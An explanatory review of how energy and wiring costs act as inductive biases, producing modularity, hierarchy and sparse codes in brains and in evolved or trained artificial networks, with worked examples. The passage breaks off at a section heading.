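# Physical constraints as inductive biases in brains and artificial networks

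## Inductive biases and the costs a brain pays

A brain has limited energy and space. Every connection between its nerve cells takes up room and needs upkeep, and every signal uses energy. An artificial neural network, a program made of simple linked units whose connection strengths change during training, normally works without these constraints, and a link between two distant units takes a computer the same amount of work as a link between neighbours. Researchers can add similar constraints by penalizing the network for its wiring or its activity while it learns. Networks trained this way often resemble brains in some respects. Their units form groups, only a few units are active at once, and units with similar responses end up side by side.

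In machine learning, an *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its data equally well. Scarce energy and space limit how much a brain can do, but they can also be seen as inductive biases because they help determine which of many workable solutions it arrives at.

### How a cost selects a solution

A simple network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of its two connections. If the training data contain only one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2, then every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data exactly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0). These solutions can give different outputs for other inputs. For the inputs (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) give 1 and the weights (2, 0) give 2, and the data don't determine which is right.

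If the first input is 1 mm from the output, the second is 3 mm away, and each connection is penalized by its strength times its length, the pair (1, 1) has a penalty of 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4, while (2, 0) has 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. A learner that minimizes this penalty settles on (2, 0) and ignores the distant input. Penalizing the square of each weight instead reverses the ranking, with a penalty of 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). The choice of penalty therefore determines how the network will treat cases it has never seen. The length penalty leads to the right rule from too little data if the true answer depends only on the nearby input, but to the wrong one if both inputs matter.

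Researchers usually write such a charge, called a *penalty*, into the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + γ × cost

The task loss measures the network's errors on its training data. The cost is a quantity such as total connection length, and γ (gamma) sets how heavily it counts against the task loss. In the example, with squared error as the task loss, the total is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + γ(|w₁| + 3|w₂|). At γ = 0, all pairs of weights that add up to 2 give the same total. At a very small γ, the penalty does little more than break this tie, and training ends with w₂ at zero and w₁ just under 2. At γ = 1, the best w₁ is 1.5. The network gets its one training case slightly wrong, because the error adds only 0.25 to the task loss while the shorter connection takes 0.5 off the penalty. From γ = 4 upwards, the total is lowest when the network has no connections at all.

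Larger networks show the same pattern. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify recordings of spoken digits while the units moved in a two-dimensional space. A stronger penalty on connections lowered accuracy and left fewer connections. When the penalty also grew with distance, each increase in its strength made the network more modular. At the strongest setting, some of the networks without the distance term stopped using the connections among their hidden units altogether.

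*Modularity*, written Q, is the fraction of a network's connections that fall within groups of units, minus the fraction expected by chance. If a network divides into two halves with equal numbers of connections, and 80% of all connections run within a half, then Q = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because random wiring would put about 50% there. Q measures only the wiring, not *functional specialization*, which is whether the groups do different parts of a task. A network can have either modularity or functional specialization without the other.

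Explicit penalties are only one source of inductive bias. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that many kinds of network could in principle solve a task with any algorithm, yet trained networks often match brain recordings. They attribute the match to a poorly understood bias of training towards simple solutions and to a few biological constraints, namely non-negative firing rates and limited energy and space. Even in a linear network, many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and a penalty on the weights removes that freedom. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their wider thesis, that a handful of such details explains most of the match, is far from established, especially for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm.

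### What the brain spends

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and accounts for 20% of its resting metabolism, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Its share peaks in early childhood, at up to half of the body's basal energy needs.

Researchers can estimate how much energy the brain uses for signaling by counting ions. Neurons signal by letting sodium ions in, and a molecular pump then pushes them out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions. The energy each process uses can therefore be calculated from the number of ions that enter. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, did this for rodents and concluded that 47% of the energy went on spikes, the brief electrical pulses that travel down a neuron's output fibre, or axon. Another 34%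 went on the effects of transmitter on the receiving side of synapses, the junctions between neurons.

That calculation used a sodium value from the squid's giant axon, where sodium flows in while potassium flows out. The two currents partly cancel, so a spike takes about four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. Later recordings from mammalian cortex found that spikes there take only 24% more than the minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used the new value, and the spikes' share fell to 21%. In the table, "synapses" covers receptors and the release and recycling of transmitter, and "housekeeping" covers upkeep such as replacing worn-out proteins.

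| Estimate | Share of | Spikes | Synapses | Resting potentials | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | signalling energy | 47% | at least 37% | 13% | left out |
| Howarth and colleagues | signalling energy | 21% | 59% | 20% | left out |
| Howarth and colleagues | all energy | 16% | 44% | 15% | 25% |
| Jamadar and colleagues | all energy | 9% | 61% | 20% | 11% |

The housekeeping column is the least certain. Howarth and colleagues assumed 25% but cite estimates of up to 50%. Their predicted total, 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, is below the 33 to 50 measured in rats. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* estimates about 45% from experiments that block the sodium pump.

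The revision matters for anyone who wants to build an energy constraint into an artificial network. A penalty on firing alone now omits the larger use of energy, which is the synaptic transmission each spike triggers. That transmission uses more energy when the spike reaches more or stronger connections. Because firing still drives both uses of energy, the old conclusion that a brain should keep most of its neurons quiet still broadly holds. Attwell and Laughlin's prediction that at most 15% of neurons would be active at the same time rests on the older, higher estimate of the energy a spike uses.

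Communication appears to use far more energy than computation in the human cortex, 35 times more by Levy and Calvert's (2021) estimate. Long axons also use energy when they carry no signals. In white matter, the tissue of long insulated axons that links distant regions, Jamadar and colleagues attribute 58% of energy use to maintaining resting potentials and only 18% to signalling.

Wire takes up space as well. A microlitre of cortex, a cube one millimetre on a side, holds about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 km of axon. Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, asked what fraction of the tissue the wire (axons plus dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals) should fill. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they push everything else apart, and the signals then have further to go. Let φ be the fraction that wire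 fills now, let every axon's diameter change by a factor d, and let the tissue's linear size change as a result by a factor x. The volume of wire goes as cross-section times length, and the rest of the tissue keeps its volume, so

x³ = φd²x + (1 − φ).

In axons without an insulating sheath, signal speed rises with the square root of diameter d, so the delay over a path of length x is proportional to x/√d. Starting from the present state, where d and x are both 1, a slight increase in d lengthens the paths at a rate of 2φ/(3 − φ) and speeds up the signals at a rate of 1/2. Delay is lowest when these rates are equal, and solving 2φ/(3 − φ) = 1/2 gives φ = 3/5.

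Electron micrographs of three regions of mouse cortex gave wire fractions close to 3/5: 0.59 in visual cortex, 0.62 in olfactory cortex and 0.54 in the hippocampus, with an average of 0.585. The samples left out cell bodies and blood vessels. Including them would put the fraction between 50% and 66%, depending on whether they count as wire. Chklovskii and colleagues caution that evolution may have optimized some other property, with 3/5 as a by-product.

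### More wire than the minimum

An earlier paper from the same group, Chklovskii and Stevens (1999), *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, concluded that any rearrangement of neurons that used more wire would sacrifice computing power. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, tested a version of a separate idea, that brains use as little wire as possible, on the macaque monkey and the roundworm *C. elegans*. For the macaque, they took the known positions of 95 areas of the cortex and the 2,402 known connections among them, and had a search algorithm shuffle the areas among those positions while keeping the connections the same. The best arrangement it found needed 32% less wire than the real one. For 277 neurons of the worm, the reduction was 48%.

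Part of the macaque saving is physically impossible, because cortical areas differ greatly in size and a small one cannot change places with a large one without displacing its neighbours. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas within 5% of each other in size, the saving fell to 12.5%. That rule excluded 96% of all swaps, so 12.5% may be too low. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, ran the same kind of search on brain scans of 280 people and found smaller savings on both tests, 21.6% on average with free swaps and 3.4% with swaps between regions of similar volume. So the human layout comes close to the minimum on the stricter test but does not reach it.

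Wire length clearly does constrain how brains are laid out. Randomly rearranging the macaque's brain areas always increased the total length, by at least 14%, and most connections in both species are short. The remaining long connections give signals more direct routes. More than 10% of the macaque's connections span over 40 mm, when the greatest possible distance is 69 mm. Kaiser and Hilgetag built comparison networks that kept the areas in place and used only the shortest possible connections. These needed up to 90% less wire, but signals had to pass through significantly more intermediate stations, while the real networks came near the lowest possible number of steps. Each extra step adds delay, noise and a chance that the message is lost, since a single synapse fails to release its transmitter between 50% and 90% of the time.

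Hayward and colleagues suggest a further benefit. In their simulations, the wire-saving layouts showed about 20% less variation over time in how closely the regions' rhythms aligned, a property that other researchers associate with flexible thinking. This evidence is weaker than the wiring counts because it comes from a simplified model that treats each region as a single oscillator.

The two groups' results are compatible because they concern different scales. Chklovskii and Stevens reasoned about a small block of cortex, whereas the large savings in wire appear across whole nervous systems. When Kaiser and Hilgetag searched among 11 neighbouring prefrontal areas, they found the real layout optimal. In the objective above, speed and reliability count towards the task, and wire counts towards the cost. A real brain behaves as if γ were well above zero but well below the value at which saving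 wire would override everything else.

### When a cost acts

A cost can shape a nervous system over evolution, during an individual's development and learning, or from moment to moment while the brain works.

Energy limits shape brains over evolution because animals must be able to feed their brains to survive. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A lineage that adds neurons must therefore get roughly the same amount of extra glucose for each one. These limits affect how a newborn's brain is arranged before it has learned anything.

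During development and learning, limits on energy and space affect which connections form and which persist. A growing child's brain uses a lot of energy to remodel its synapses. Lasting memories themselves also seem to require a lot of energy. In flies, memories that require making new proteins use much more energy than memories that do not, though *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* notes that nobody knows which process consumes it. If the cortex already holds as many synapses as it can without losing speed, as Chklovskii and colleagues argue, new synapses have to displace old ones. A penalty in an artificial network's training objective corresponds most closely to this stage, since it acts while the weights are changing.

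From moment to moment, the brain uses energy for spikes and signal transmission. Goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over its ongoing activity, according to Jamadar and colleagues. This suggests that the pressure to save energy acts mainly on the brain's total activity and much less on any single task. An artificial network faces a comparable constraint if its designers limit how many units can be active after training.

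The timing matters for *whole brain emulation*, which would record a particular brain's cells and connections and simulate them in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has done this for a human being. An emulation would copy an adult brain already shaped by evolution and decades of learning under physical constraints, but it would run on hardware with different constraints. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) point out in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* that ordinary processors do not need metabolic energy to maintain synapses.

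An emulation could drop a brain's physical constraints and lose little if the useful structure they produced early on persists without them. If that structure lasts only while the constraints apply, an emulation that kept learning without them might gradually come to generalize differently from the person it was copied from.

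## How a price on connections produces modules

Different regions of the adult brain do different jobs, but evidence from newborns has raised doubts that this is true at birth. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, therefore looked for a way the division could arise during development. They trained an artificial network to recognize an object and report its location, with a built-in preference for connections between nearby units. Separate groups of units came to handle the two tasks.

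In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) trace the idea that saving wire makes nervous systems modular as a side effect to the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. They note that other researchers failed to reproduce Jacobs and Jordan's result with different learning algorithms. In those simulations, the architecture depended on how training scored the networks' errors, and the most efficient scoring always produced non-modular networks. A preference for short connections might therefore produce modules only with particular learning rules.

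Clune and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving out learning. Their networks have fixed weights during their lifetimes and change only through mutation and selection between generations.

### The eight-pixel retina

Each network has eight inputs representing the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Either half may contain an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns that differs slightly between the halves. The network must determine whether both halves contain an object. Each network is tested on all 256 possible images, and its performance is the share it classifies correctly.

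The network has three layers between its inputs and its single output, with at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and each layer connects only to the next. Weights can be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a threshold, then outputs a number close to either −1 or 1. The network's answer is yes if the last unit's output is zero or more.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials in which selection depended on performance alone and 50 in which it also depended on wiring cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the other units were placed to minimize that sum. Each trial started with 1,000 random networks and ran for 25,000 generations. Better networks tended to leave more copies, and each copy could mutate, with a 20% chance of gaining a connection, a 20% chance of losing one, and smaller chances of a change in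 any given weight or threshold.

This set-up has no γ because the connection cost is a separate objective instead of a term added to the error. One network beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Accuracy matters more to an animal than saving wire, so the algorithm considered the cost only 25% of the time and otherwise compared networks on performance alone. Like γ, that probability sets how much the cost counts, and the results held when Clune and colleagues raised it to as much as 100%.

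| Outcome | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (median Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one unit that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

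Networks evolved with a penalty on connections were also more accurate than networks selected for performance alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that the penalty made evolution's search easier by leaving fewer units and connections to adjust. Modules may have helped as well, because a mutation inside one module doesn't change the others.

For the last two rows of the table, Clune and colleagues took 50 networks with perfect scores from each regime and changed the task to detecting whether there was an object on at least one side. The two subproblems are the same as before, so a network that detects left and right objects separately only has to change how it combines the two results. A network that mixes all eight pixels from the first layer onwards has to change much more.

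The comparison starts from equal performance, which makes the difference in speed more convincing, but it does not isolate the effect of modularity. The networks that evolved under a wiring cost were also sparser, and they stayed under that cost while they adapted. Perfect networks were much rarer without the cost. Clune and colleagues needed 320 trials to collect 50 of them on the "both sides" problem, compared with 110 trials with the cost.

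### Why cheap networks that work are modular

Networks that give the same answers have the same accuracy, however modular they are. Suppose 20 of a network's 40 connections run within its left or right half, and the other 20 cross between the halves. Chance would also put half of the connections within the halves, so the modularity is Q = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Suppose also that the task needs only 4 of the crossing connections, to combine the two answers at the end, and that the effects of the other 16 cancel out or are too weak to change any unit's output. Removing those 16 leaves every answer the same, but 20 of the remaining 24 connections now run within a half, so Q rises to 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33.

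If selection depends only on performance, the two networks are tied. A wiring penalty breaks the tie in favour of the second, as the length penalty did with the two-input network in the previous section. Connections that the task needs survive because removing them would reduce accuracy. If the task consists of separate subproblems, most of the needed connections lie within them, so the remaining wiring follows the divisions in the task.

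Clune and colleagues checked this by searching for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks across the whole range, including many that were high-cost and non-modular. Below a certain cost, though, perfect networks were more modular the lower their cost. Populations selected for performance alone often stayed in the high-cost, non-modular region, and some got stuck in places that contained no perfect network.

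Sparse networks also tend to be modular whatever they compute, because it is usually possible to divide them by cutting only a few connections. Clune and colleagues again found that low connection cost was associated with high Q among randomly generated networks not selected for accuracy. Part of the modularity in their main result is therefore a general property of networks with low connection cost, and part reflects the task.

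Their control experiments help separate the two parts. In one, the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task with no subproblems. Networks with a wiring cost still became more modular than networks without one, though less so than on the ordinary retina task. Another control shuffled the input positions at the start of each trial, so the pixels of one half were no longer side by side. Modularity (Q) was 0.35, not significantly different from the result with ordered inputs. The modules therefore did not depend on the left and right pixels starting out in separate places.

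Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, also raised both performance and modularity. Using a random number as the second objective raised neither, so the gain did not come from merely having two objectives. Evolution for performance alone produced neither fewer connections nor modular networks, even when mutations were ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one.

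The result also held for logic problems built from the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks computing five of these functions side by side formed separate modules in nearly every trial with a wiring penalty and in almost none without it. Networks can become modular for other reasons, including goals that change over time. Combining changing goals with a wiring penalty produced more modularity than either did alone.

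### Modules inside modules

Brains have modules at several scales, with small groups inside larger ones. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) used similar simulated evolution to test whether a wiring cost also produces this arrangement. In their main problem, the network receives eight ones and zeros, which form four neighbouring pairs. The problem can be solved in three stages. The first checks whether both values in each pair are 1, the second applies "exclusive or" to the four answers two at a time, and the third checks whether both results are 1. For the input 00 11 01 11, the first stage gives 0, 1, 0, 1, the second gives 1 and 1, and the answer is yes. Selection depends only on the final answer, so a network can reach it another way.

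Networks evolved with a penalty on connections tended to follow the stages of the problem, solving more of the intermediate problems than networks evolved for performance alone, which usually mixed all the inputs in the first layer. Both kinds ended up about equally accurate, but the penalized networks reached that accuracy in fewer generations and adapted faster to related problems.

Hierarchy and modularity were so closely correlated (0.92) that one might be a by-product of the other. Mengistu and colleagues therefore evolved a third set of networks under selection for accuracy, low wiring cost and *low* modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate problems and adapted faster. A wiring cost can therefore give a network a useful internal division of labour even when selection keeps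 its modularity score, Q, low.

### Distance, strength and communicability

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, put the wiring cost into learning instead of evolution. Their networks are recurrent, which means that units send signals to each other in loops and so can hold information over time. Each unit has a fixed position in a three-dimensional space. Training minimizes the task loss plus γ times the penalty

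Σ |wᵢⱼ| × dᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ,

summed over all pairs of units i and j.

The first factor, |wᵢⱼ|, is the strength of the connection. Because it is an absolute value, inhibitory connections are penalized as much as excitatory ones. On its own, this factor is the standard L1 sparsity penalty, which tends to drive weak and unnecessary weights to zero.

The second factor, dᵢⱼ, is the straight-line distance between the two units. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), 100 units occupy a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Neighbours are one step apart and opposite corners about 6.4, so if the other factors are equal, the penalty on a connection between opposite corners is about 6.4 times the penalty on one between neighbours.

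The third factor, cᵢⱼ, is *communicability*, which measures how easily signals can get from one unit to the other by any route, direct or indirect. To calculate it, one first divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two units' total connection strengths, so that a few very large weights cannot dominate the result. Calling the resulting matrix A, the communicabilities are the entries of

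C = eᴬ = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An entry of A gives the direct connection between two units. The matching entry of A² adds up all routes of two steps, multiplying the two weights along each route, and A³ does the same for three steps. The growing divisors make longer routes count for less.

In a ring of four units with equal weights, each unit has two partners, and the communicability between neighbours is 0.59. In a triangle with equal weights, each unit again has two partners, but each pair is also connected through the third unit, and the communicability is 0.70. A connection in the triangle is penalised about a fifth more than one of the same length and strength in the ring. So when units have equally many partners, the communicability factor increases the penalty on a connection if other short routes already link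 its two ends. Unlike distance, which stays fixed during training, communicability changes whenever the weights change.

Achterberg and colleagues gave their networks simple inference problems. In the one that Sheeran and colleagues reused, a goal appears in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps and then disappears. After a gap of 10 steps, the network receives two options and has to choose the one closer to the goal, so it must hold the goal in memory and then combine it with new information.

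Like primate cortex, the trained networks had both modules and *small-world* wiring, in which units cluster into dense groups and a few links between groups let a signal reach any unit in a small number of steps. Macaque cortex has a similar balance, with many short connections and a few long ones.

Units with similar functions lay near each other, and many units had mixed selectivity. In the choice task, such a unit might respond strongly only when the goal is in a particular corner and a particular option is available. The right choice depends on the goal and the options together, so a response to the combination carries information that a response to either alone does not. A wiring penalty can thus produce modules without making each unit respond to only one variable.

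Achterberg and colleagues conclude that these brain features are closely linked and may arise from the same basic pressures. However, the penalty combines three factors, and the overall result does not show which factor produces which feature.

### Separating distance from sparsity

To separate the effects of the penalty's parts, Sheeran and colleagues trained networks with four versions of it: strength alone, strength times distance, strength times communicability, and all three together. For each version, they trained 1,000 ordinary networks on the goal task across a range of values of γ. They also trained 100 networks whose units communicate in spikes, as neurons do, to recognize spoken digits in English and German. The ordinary networks reached over 90% accuracy, and the spiking networks reached over 45% on the digit task, where guessing gives 5%.

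Modularity rose during training even under the plain sparsity penalty, which does not depend on where units are. It rose further under the full penalty, in both kinds of network and on both tasks. Sparsity alone can therefore produce some modularity, as Clune and colleagues also found when they penalized the number of connections regardless of length. The two penalties differed more in the kind of modules they produced than in the amount of modularity.

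Sheeran and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly a unit's total connection strength is spread across its connections. They expressed each connection's strength as a share of that total. Four equally strong connections have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four connections. If one connection has 85% of the strength and the others have 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

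Among networks trained with the full penalty, the more modular ones had lower entropy, with their strength concentrated in fewer connections. Modular networks trained for sparsity alone had high entropy. A sparsity penalty lets any units form a group, and 100 units can be divided into groups in a great many ways. A distance penalty removes most of these options because it favours groups of neighbours. Networks penalised for distance but not for communicability had the lowest entropy, so the distance penalty seems to cause most of the concentration.

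In the networks with the full penalty, stronger connections also tended to be shorter. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the strength was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. This weakening suggests that the task came to require some exceptions to the pattern. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports a similar change in recurrent networks with the geometry of a real brain. Geometry shaped these networks early in training, and its influence partly faded as they learned the task. Only the networks with spatial positions predicted activity in brain scans, and their predictions depended on each region being in its true place.

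The penalty also changed how activity develops over time. To a first approximation, a recurrent network's activity is a combination of patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue. A pattern with a real eigenvalue grows or fades, while one with a complex eigenvalue turns into other patterns and back again, so the network oscillates. Oscillation requires asymmetric connections between units, such as unit A exciting unit B while B inhibits A.

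The distance between two units is the same in both directions. As γ increased, the weights in the two directions became more alike, and the eigenvalues of networks with the full penalty became almost entirely real. The eigenvalues were also more evenly spread in size than under the sparsity penalty. Sheeran and colleagues suggest that this gives the network a wider range of timescales to work with. If so, a penalty on wiring affects which connections survive and also favours networks in which activity fades at many different speeds over networks in which it circulates.

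How modular a network becomes depends on the strength of the penalty. In *Paying the price for reach* (2025), a rising wiring penalty made recurrent networks sparser, more modular and more small-world, and all of them still solved their cognitive tasks accurately. Their average connection length fell, but they kept a few important long connections. The best results came at penalty strengths (γ) between 0.05 and 0.10, but networks of 100 or more units responded to higher penalties differently from networks of 50. A value of γ that suits a small model may therefore not suit a larger one.

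In all these networks, long connections are penalized and bring no benefit. In the network of Mészáros and colleagues, whose units can move, distance is useful because signals take longer to reach distant units. Tasks that depend on timing, such as recognizing spoken digits, can use this delay. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that if units were free to move and distance brought no benefit, the units would all drift to the centre, where connections would carry no penalty and there would be no reason to form local groups.

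The comparison of penalties also shows that clustering and modularity are different properties. Clustering measures how often two partners of a unit are also connected to each other, forming a triangle. Plain sparsity penalties raised clustering more than distance-dependent ones did. Yet without the distance term, modularity (Q) peaked at a moderate penalty instead of continuing to rise. The measures differ because triangles can be scattered across a network without forming a few large groups.

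Some preference for short connections appeared even without a penalty. Mészáros and colleagues cut the longest 5% to 30% of connections in networks trained without one. Accuracy fell less in networks with movable units than in networks that could set each delay separately. Cutting also raised modularity (Q) in the movable networks by more than it would in random wiring. Physical space can therefore favour local structure through delays as well as through a wiring penalty.

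### Modules without specialization, and specialization without modules

A module in the wiring does not necessarily perform a separate function. When Clune and colleagues added a wiring cost on their retina task, the most modular division of the network separated the left inputs from the right in 56% of trials, and only 39% of trials produced units that solved each half perfectly. The wiring cost also raised the modularity score Q on the task that has no subproblems.

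Mészáros and colleagues had the same difficulty with trained networks. They could predict a unit's position quite accurately from the inputs it responded to, and sounds of similar frequency tended to connect to the same area, but it remained unclear what each cluster of neighbouring units contributed to recognizing digits. They think the task may be too simple to need specialized groups, and propose testing tasks that have distinct parts.

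The opposite case is the third set of networks of Mengistu and colleagues, which solved more of the intermediate problems than networks evolved for performance alone but had the same low modularity. Different units did different parts of the task without forming separate groups, so calculating Q from the wiring diagram would not have revealed the specialization. Q is therefore a poor guide to which parts do what in a brain reconstructed from its connections.

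A penalty on wiring does not have to put each function in one compact patch. In *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, Sevenster (2025) trained networks on several tasks, with units placed according to the geometry of the cortex and inputs entering only at the primary sensory areas. The results suggest that the widely distributed networks brains use for thinking may arise under wiring constraints, at least when the properties of single neurons also vary gradually across the cortex. A unit that combines sight and sound needs connections to both the visual and auditory areas, whose positions are fixed however strong the penalty is.

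Reduced wiring and modularity can also be entirely unrelated. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, studied reservoir computers, in which training changes only the readout and leaves a randomly connected recurrent network fixed. The reservoirs had to predict a chaotic system, described by an equation, in which small errors grow quickly. A genetic algorithm adjusted five settings in populations of 300 reservoirs, including the number of units and the number of connections per unit, and selected only for accurate prediction.

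Over the generations, the average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29 on Dehghani's scale, with half of the drop complete after about six generations. Average Q stayed within 0.002 of zero throughout, so the reservoirs had practically no modules. Dehghani concludes that evolution held modularity at an intermediate value of 0.44 while it reduced the cost. But 0.44 is the position of the average on a scale from the lowest Q in the population (−0.028) to the highest (0.036), and a Q of zero lies 44% of the way between them.

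The experiment is weak evidence about whether penalizing wiring produces modules, because it did not penalize wiring. The genetic algorithm also could not choose individual connections. It set the number of connections per unit, and a random procedure placed them. Across the population, connection cost and modularity each correlated at most very weakly with prediction error. The reservoirs do show that a network's connection cost can fall by more than half without the network becoming modular. Clune and colleagues got modules when selection could keep or discard individual connections, which a general reduction in wiring does not allow. The networks of Achterberg and colleagues had the same freedom during training.

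## How a price on activity produces sparse and predictive codes

The brain uses most of its signalling energy for firing and the synaptic transmission that firing triggers, so researchers have also trained networks with a penalty on activity. This penalty changes the network's *code*, the way its units' activity represents an input, whereas a wiring penalty changes which units connect. Networks trained with an activity penalty often develop a *sparse code*, in which few units are active for any one input, or a *predictive code*, in which activity mainly signals what the network failed to predict.

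### Sparse codes for natural images

Neurons called simple cells, in the first visual area of the cortex, respond to an edge or bar of a particular orientation and width at a particular place. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, looked for a principle that would explain this preference. They described a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns,

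I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y),

where I is the brightness at each point, φᵢ is the pattern belonging to unit i, and aᵢ is the unit's activity, or how much of that pattern the patch contains. The patterns stay the same for all images, while the activities differ from one image to the next. Training minimizes

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σᵢ).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is the penalty on activity, and λ (lambda) sets its strength, as γ did for wiring. The function S grows with activity; examples are |x| and log(1 + x²). Dividing by σᵢ, the typical size of the unit's activity, prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its activities and enlarging the patterns to match.

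The penalty is lower when the same sum of squared activities is concentrated in fewer units. With S = |x| and both σ equal to 1, two units with activities of 1 and 0 have a penalty of 1, while two units with activities of about 0.71 each have a penalty of about 1.42.

For each image, the activities settle first. A unit becomes more active the better its pattern matches the image, but other active units with overlapping patterns inhibit it, and the penalty on activity pushes it towards zero. Then the patterns change slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained 192 patterns this way on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Their average length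 was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

Edges appear because they describe natural scenes with few active units. A single edge changes the brightness of many pixels together, so a code with one unit per pixel would need many active units to describe it, while a code with edge patterns needs only a few. The learned patterns depend on the images. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from a few scattered pixels, the same procedure learned single pixels, and when they used a few gratings of parallel stripes, it learned gratings. The penalty selects the patterns that describe the data with the fewest active units, much as a wiring penalty produces modules that follow the divisions in the task.

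Without the penalty, only reconstruction accuracy matters, so any set of patterns that can be combined to reproduce every patch does equally well. Principal components analysis, a common way to choose among these sets, finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variation in the images as possible. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and most look nothing like the preferences of any known cortical cell. They also look the same when the training images are noise that has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes but lacks edges.

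Principal components analysis misses the edges because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. To show this, Olshausen and Field took an image of squiggly lines and generated a new one with matching statistics for every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and the new image had no lines. When they matched the statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks of pixels instead, the new image contained short line segments. A sparsity penalty makes a network sensitive to these larger groups of pixels because one unit can then represent many pixels.

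Olshausen and Field argued for sparseness mainly in terms of information. They wanted the units to be as independent as possible, and they conjectured that each natural image consists of a few elements from a large set. The sparseness penalty also serves as a crude measure of energy use, although activities in their model can be negative, unlike firing rates. The model leaves out other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for a direction of movement, and the more complex responses of later visual areas.

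In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied codes with more patterns than the images have dimensions. Many combinations of activities then give the same image, even when the patterns are fixed, so the penalty also determines which units respond to each image.

### From sparse to predictive codes

Sparse coding treats each image on its own, but a brain receives a stream of inputs in which earlier ones often help predict later ones. In *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, Price and Gavornik (2022) use messages made of four letters to show how prediction can shorten a code. If A, B, C and D are equally common and follow each other at random, each letter takes two binary digits to send. Now suppose each letter has a 70% chance of being followed by the next one in the alphabet, with A following D, and a 10% chance of being followed by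 each of the other three, including itself. A code can then use one digit for the expected letter and two or three for the rest, which averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 digits per letter. All four letters are still equally common, so the reduction comes entirely from prediction.

The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain save activity in a similar way. They respond weakly to light that is constant over time or uniform across space, and strongly to sudden changes. This compression matters because the human optic nerve has about a million fibres for a hundred million light-sensitive cells.

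*Predictive coding* is also the name of a more specific theory of the cortex. It holds that higher areas continually predict the activity of lower areas and inhibit whatever matches the prediction, leaving mainly the errors for further processing. Many versions assume separate groups of prediction units and error units, and modellers have usually wired this arrangement into their networks by hand.

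### A network that cancels its input

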